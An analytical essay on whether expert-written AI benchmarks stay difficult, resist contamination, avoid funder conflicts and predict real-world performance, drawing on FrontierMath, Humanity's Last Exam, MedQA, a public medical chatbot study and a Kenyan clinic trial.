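The top score rose by about 30 points in the year to August 2026, or 2.5 points a month. If experts are right to dispute 15.4% of the answers, the practical maximum is about 85%. At the same pace, scores would reach it around mid-2027. The exam would then have been useful for about two and a half years, which works out to roughly $17,000 of prize money a month.

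FrontierMath lost its difficulty faster. No model solved more than 2% of the problems in November 2024. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest tier. Problems that take a mathematician days to solve are expensive to write, but they don't necessarily stay difficult for longer than cheaper ones.

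### Private questions and upkeep

Keeping questions private protects a test from contamination, but a private question costs as much to write and check as a public one. A private set also has to be large to be informative. Suppose an organiser compares a model's score on 2,500 public questions with its score on 500 private ones. If both scores are near 50%, the margin of error for the difference is about ±4.8 points, so the comparison could miss a smaller advantage from memorised answers.

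Humanity's Last Exam has a private question set, but its leaderboard page in August 2025 listed no scores on it. Readers therefore couldn't use the private set to judge how much memorisation had raised the public scores.

Keeping test questions private can also rule out testing a model, because its developer may keep copies of the prompts people send it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to test one model because doing so would have exposed the private questions.

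Rolling updates replace old questions with new ones. Replacing a fifth of Humanity's Last Exam each year would cost $100,000 a year in prizes, at $200 per question, not counting the cost of review. Testers would also have to run older models on the new questions to keep scores comparable.

Running the newest models has become expensive too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the company's general index in November 2026. At that price, running one model on 500 new questions would cost about $13,000. Short exam questions would probably cost less, because the index includes long tasks with many steps.

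### Who pays for the tests

These costs are hard for a small research group to cover, and the companies that can afford them often have an interest in the results. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
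- It has all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems.
- Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these arrangements. The Decoder reported that the public learned of OpenAI's role on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems and who had access to them until later. It acknowledged that it should have been more open, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

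Access to the test could help a developer even if it never trained a model on the solutions. Its researchers could see what kinds of problem the test contains, prepare similar practice material, or choose the version of a model that does best. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did any of these things. The holdout set offers some protection, but a score near 50% on 50 problems has a margin of ±14 points, so only a large advantage would be detectable. OpenAI also has the statements of those problems and could work out solutions itself.

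Despite any advantage from this access, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest tier, well behind Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no access to the problems. OpenAI's own test, GDPval, did not obviously favour its models either. When OpenAI published it, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

Companies that sell training data have a different conflict of interest. Scale AI sells expert-written data to AI developers, but it also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, supplied the reviewers and publishes a leaderboard. A low score on an expert test suggests that models need more of the data Scale sells. If a developer buys data from the same experts who write the tests, its models may also do better on those tests than on other work in the field.

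Epoch AI is also connected to this market. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left to help lead Mechanize, a company that builds benchmarks and training data, but he still advises Epoch AI.

A vendor's choice of pass threshold can also affect how bad the results look, even if every question is sound. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, which sells training data, tests models on tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, but a pass required 95% of the rubric. If a rubric had 20 equal criteria and a model met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet at least 19 of them in only 18% of attempts. A strict threshold makes sense for tax returns, where one mistake can be costly, but a 10.8% pass rate sounds much worse than a report that the model had met most of the criteria.

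## Do expert-written scores measure and predict what they claim to?

Organisers pay specialists to write tests because they want scores that show how well a model would do the specialists' work. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Specialists know what good work in their field looks like.
2. The tasks they write are a fair sample of that work.
3. A model that scores well on the sample will therefore do well at the work itself.

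Specialists usually know the facts and procedures of their field, although their answer keys contain errors and physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases. Their judgments are less reliable when they can't see the results of the work, since a doctor can approve a treatment plan without learning whether the patient got better. It is even harder to show that the tasks represent the work and that the scores predict how a model will perform in use.

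### How developers choose their tasks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how often developers check what their tests measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing read those and kept 445. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, so the review's percentages are approximate.

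| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were also contested, as with "harmlessness", which different developers understand differently.

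The choice of tasks can change which model looks better. Suppose a job is 90% routine tasks and 10% difficult ones. Model A gets 95% of the routine tasks and 40% of the difficult ones right, while model B gets 85% and 60%. Across the whole job, A scores 89.5% and B scores 82.5%, but a test of only difficult tasks would put B ahead by 20 points. Many expert-written tests are like this because their organisers remove tasks that models can already do.

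In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in what benchmarks cover, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of recognisable concepts. Across ten popular benchmarks, English football was among the most heavily covered concepts, while 314 concepts were missing altogether. Not every concept needs a test, but some of the missing ones were legal and might matter to lawyers.

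Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers:

- Define what the benchmark measures, and what it leaves out.
- Measure only that, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
- Explain the weaknesses of any material taken from older tests.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
- Report margins of error and use statistical tests to compare models.
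- Study the mistakes that models make.
- Give reasons for believing that the score means what the developers say it means.

Hiring specialists may help with some of these problems, such as defining good work, but it doesn't produce a representative sample or a margin of error. The review doesn't record the item writers' qualifications, so it can't show whether expert-written tests have fewer defects. It also stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam.

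### Checking a medical test against patients' records

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should validate medical benchmarks the way psychologists validate questionnaires. For a depression questionnaire, researchers check whether the questions cover the recognised symptoms. One study found that the Beck Depression Inventory fully covered six of the nine official criteria, partly covered two and left out agitation. Researchers also check whether the scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Hospital records would allow similar checks on medical benchmarks for AI.

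To show that this is feasible, Alaa and colleagues took MedQA licensing exam questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. They matched each question to ten real patient notes in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, then compared each model's accuracy on the questions and on the real cases. The table shows four of the seven models. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming ten real cases for every question.

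| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if it got the matching question right | Real cases, if it got the matching question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY-MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Alaa and colleagues point out that when a model answered a MedQA question correctly, its accuracy on similar real cases was only a little higher than its overall accuracy. That comparison understates how informative MedQA was. PMY-MedLlama was about five times as likely to be right about a real case if it had answered the matching question correctly than if it had answered incorrectly. For GPT-4, however, answering the question correctly made almost no difference.

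MedQA was a poor guide to which model to choose. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between MedQA scores and real-case scores was about zero, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on MedQA but lower on the hospital's own notes.

GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge. The real cases also had no answer options, so the change of format accounts for some of the drop. The answer key was the doctor's recorded decision, which could be wrong.

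MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than real notes do. Its case descriptions contain only what the candidate needs, while real notes contain many more medical concepts, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each benchmark predicts the results, which wouldn't require sharing any patient data. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, proposes a less demanding approach, a 46-item checklist for medical benchmarks. A checklist can show that developers took sensible steps, but establishing that the scores predict anything about clinical work requires comparing them with that work.

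### A design that would isolate expertise

Models tend to score lower on expert-written tests than on generic ones, but the tests also differ in format, difficulty, age and secrecy. A researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of expertise could vary the author and the format separately. Specialists and non-specialists would each write questions on the same topics, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. One model's scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

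| | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists wrote the questions | 80% | 55% |
| Non-specialists wrote the questions | 85% | 70% |

The usual comparison is between a specialist-written test with open answers and a generic multiple-choice test. Here the scores on those two tests would differ by 30 points. But when the format is the same, having a specialist write the test changes the score by only 5 points with multiple choice and 15 points with open answers. Most of the 30 points would come from the format, or from specialists making better use of an open format.

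The researcher would have to keep everything else the same, including both groups' instructions, time and pay. All the questions would have to be new and private. The researcher should not filter them by difficulty, because that could remove a larger share of one group's questions than the other's. Other specialists would check every answer key, because non-specialists' mistakes could otherwise make their questions look harder than they are.

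A lower score doesn't make a test better, since confusing questions also lower scores. The researcher should therefore run many models on all four sets of questions and check which set's scores best predict how well those models do real work.

No published study seems to have filled all four cells, but some have varied one factor. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed the form of the answer. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professionals rate the same translations. Their results show that format and expertise can each matter, but not how much each contributes to the gap between two kinds of test.

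Psychologists have used a similar design since 1959. They measure several traits by several methods and check whether two measures of the same trait agree more closely than two measures that share only a method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Desai and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't fit the full design because nobody varied the benchmarks' features systematically.

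They could still compare formats among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a regression to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a subject. When they grouped formats only by whether a model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for subject fell to about zero.

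Many expert-written tests use models to grade answers, so two tests written by specialists in unrelated fields might rank models similarly because of how they grade. Desai and colleagues didn't compare test authors, so they can't say how much expertise would have added.

### How much rewording alone can change a score

Question features unrelated to the author can affect scores enough to confuse a comparison. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used different words, and the other referred to key things indirectly, for instance by describing an event associated with a person instead of naming them. Both versions were meant to require the same knowledge as the original.

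| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points with the new wording and 7.0 points with the indirect version. A comparison of old, public questions from exam writers with new, private ones from specialists could show a gap of this size even if both groups wrote equally good questions.

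Memorisation is a plausible reason for the drop, because MMLU has been public since 2020. For 13.8% of a separate sample of 513 questions, a web search found much of the question's wording alongside the correct answer. But GPT-4o may also have made some questions harder or less clear when rewording them. It scored 8.9 points higher on its own rewordings, which suggests they suited it better than they suited other models.

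The published figures have other problems. DeepSeek-R1's original score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in how they ran the model or read its answers seems at least as likely. Their results by subject imply an average drop of 11.5 points, whereas they report 7.0 for the same questions and models. The drop is therefore good evidence that wording can affect scores, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

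They also blanked out a word in each question, or the text of a wrong option, and asked the models to restore it. They flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised this way. That figure is probably far too high, because a fluent model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

### What an expert-written score adds to a general one

Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so a bank that already knows a model's general capability score may learn little from its score on a finance test. The finance test is useful to the extent that both scores together predict the model's performance at work better than the general score alone.

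Statisticians measure this with R², the share of the differences in performance that a prediction accounts for. With a general score G, an expert-written score E and a measure of performance at work W, the value for both scores together is:

R² = (r_WG² + r_WE² − 2 × r_WG × r_WE × r_GE) / (1 − r_GE²)

Each r is the correlation between two of the quantities. The added information is this value minus r_WG², the amount the general score predicts by itself.

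Suppose the general score has a correlation of 0.70 with performance at work and the expert-written score has one of 0.75. The general score accounts for 49% of the differences by itself. The value of the expert-written score then depends on how closely the two scores follow each other:

| Correlation between the two scores | Both scores together account for | Added information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 21 points |
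| 0.9 | 57% | 8 points |

The expert-written test is equally good in both rows. In the second, most of what it shows is already in the general score.

Studies of correlations between benchmarks suggest that benchmarks often overlap heavily in what they measure. Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with what it is supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks rank models. Except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability.

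They found much the same in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from a single ability shared by both benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy with AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Using separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning raised the AUC by only 0.011.

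Some pairs of benchmarks do measure different things. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Treating them as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, so a buyer would learn something from both scores.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its label claims. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A test of clinical or legal judgment could likewise measure mostly general ability.

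These results don't settle how much expert-written tests add. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human grading or several turns of conversation, which include some of the tests closest to professional work. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, though they suggest doing so. Correlations between tests can't show which one better predicts results outside the tests.

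### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) discusses a new book on benchmarks by Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who thinks model rankings are more trustworthy than the scores behind them. He argues this in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, mostly with evidence from image recognition.

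ImageNet, the main image benchmark of the 2010s, tests whether a program can name what is in a photograph. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* reports that when researchers built new test sets for it in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt describes a further test using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Its makers trained the best-known model designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

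A faulty answer key or an unusual selection of tasks in an expert-written test would do little harm to someone choosing between two models if the models' ranking stayed the same. Corrections to FrontierMath left the rankings broadly similar. But a hospital that wants to let a model advise patients unsupervised needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes, because even the best of ten models may be unsafe.

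Hardt gives two reasons why rankings of language models are less stable than those of image models. Language models learn from different collections of text, whereas image models were all trained on the same data. Some language models have also seen much more material like the test, so a weaker model may rank higher because it is better prepared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test, and reports that rankings on different benchmarks then agree more. This is a fairer way to compare what models can learn, but most customers use a model as its developer released it.

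The other reason is that many benchmarks combine results from different tasks. Zhang and Hardt's *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* compares this to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. If a benchmark averages ranks, adding weak models can change the winner. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

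Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but a test that covers many professions still has to combine very different tasks, and its overall ranking may suit none of those professions. The MedQA comparison also shows that an exam ranking doesn't necessarily carry over to hospital notes.

### Members of the public with a capable chatbot

A model can also do well on its own and fail to help the person using it. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being in one of ten medical situations. They had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

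Three doctors wrote the situations and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The study began with this expert-written test. Given the full description of a situation, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

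The conversations show where the information got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never gave the rest. Participants also didn't always pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were relevant. At most about two-thirds of the relevant mentions appeared in a participant's final answer.

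Small differences in wording could greatly change a model's advice. Two people sent a model similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to get emergency care.

The model that did worst when tested alone did best in conversation with users, although the differences in conversation are small enough to be chance. With only three models, the study can't show whether test rankings generally fail to hold in conversation, but it does show that a score of 95% is a poor guide to how often users will end up with the right answer.

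Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried to predict the results without human participants. They matched licensing exam questions to the ten situations, but the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones. Tests with simulated patients, such as TeleMedBench, may therefore also overestimate how well a model would do with real patients.

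The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave more out. The models are also old now. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that supplies every detail at the start wouldn't measure that improvement.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians should be better than the public at describing symptoms and judging a model's advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, built an assistant called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. OpenAI, Penda's research partner, reported in 2025 that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

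*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see most patients without a doctor. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

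| Result | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Experts rated the diagnosis as appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts rated the treatment plan as appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more likely with the assistant. Experts clearly preferred the diagnoses and plans that clinicians recorded with its help, but treatment didn't fail significantly less often. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the estimated odds of failure were lower after adjusting for clinic and clinician. The plausible range runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

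This matters for expert-written tests because their rubrics also depend on specialists' views of what a good response should contain. The assistant may have prompted clinicians to write fuller notes without changing much of what they did. For example, Agweyu and colleagues found no significant differences in antibiotic prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Many patients had infections and would probably have recovered with either plan. Experts can then be right that one plan is better even though the patient does equally well with the other.

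The effect of good advice also depends on whether clinicians follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the paper on the earlier study, the good results had depended on fitting the assistant into clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. A benchmark score for GPT-4o doesn't measure how well the assistant fits that routine or how much clinicians are encouraged to use it.

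Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and who credits the assistant with preventing a missed diagnosis. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are rare, and two weeks of follow-up might not show the benefit of finding one.

The trial tested one assistant with one model, so it can't show whether a model with a higher HealthBench score would have helped patients more. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign several models. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in treatment failures from 2.0% with one model to 1.5% with another, they would need about 10,800 patients per model, before allowing for differences between clinicians. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 in each group. Developers would probably have replaced the models before such a trial ended.
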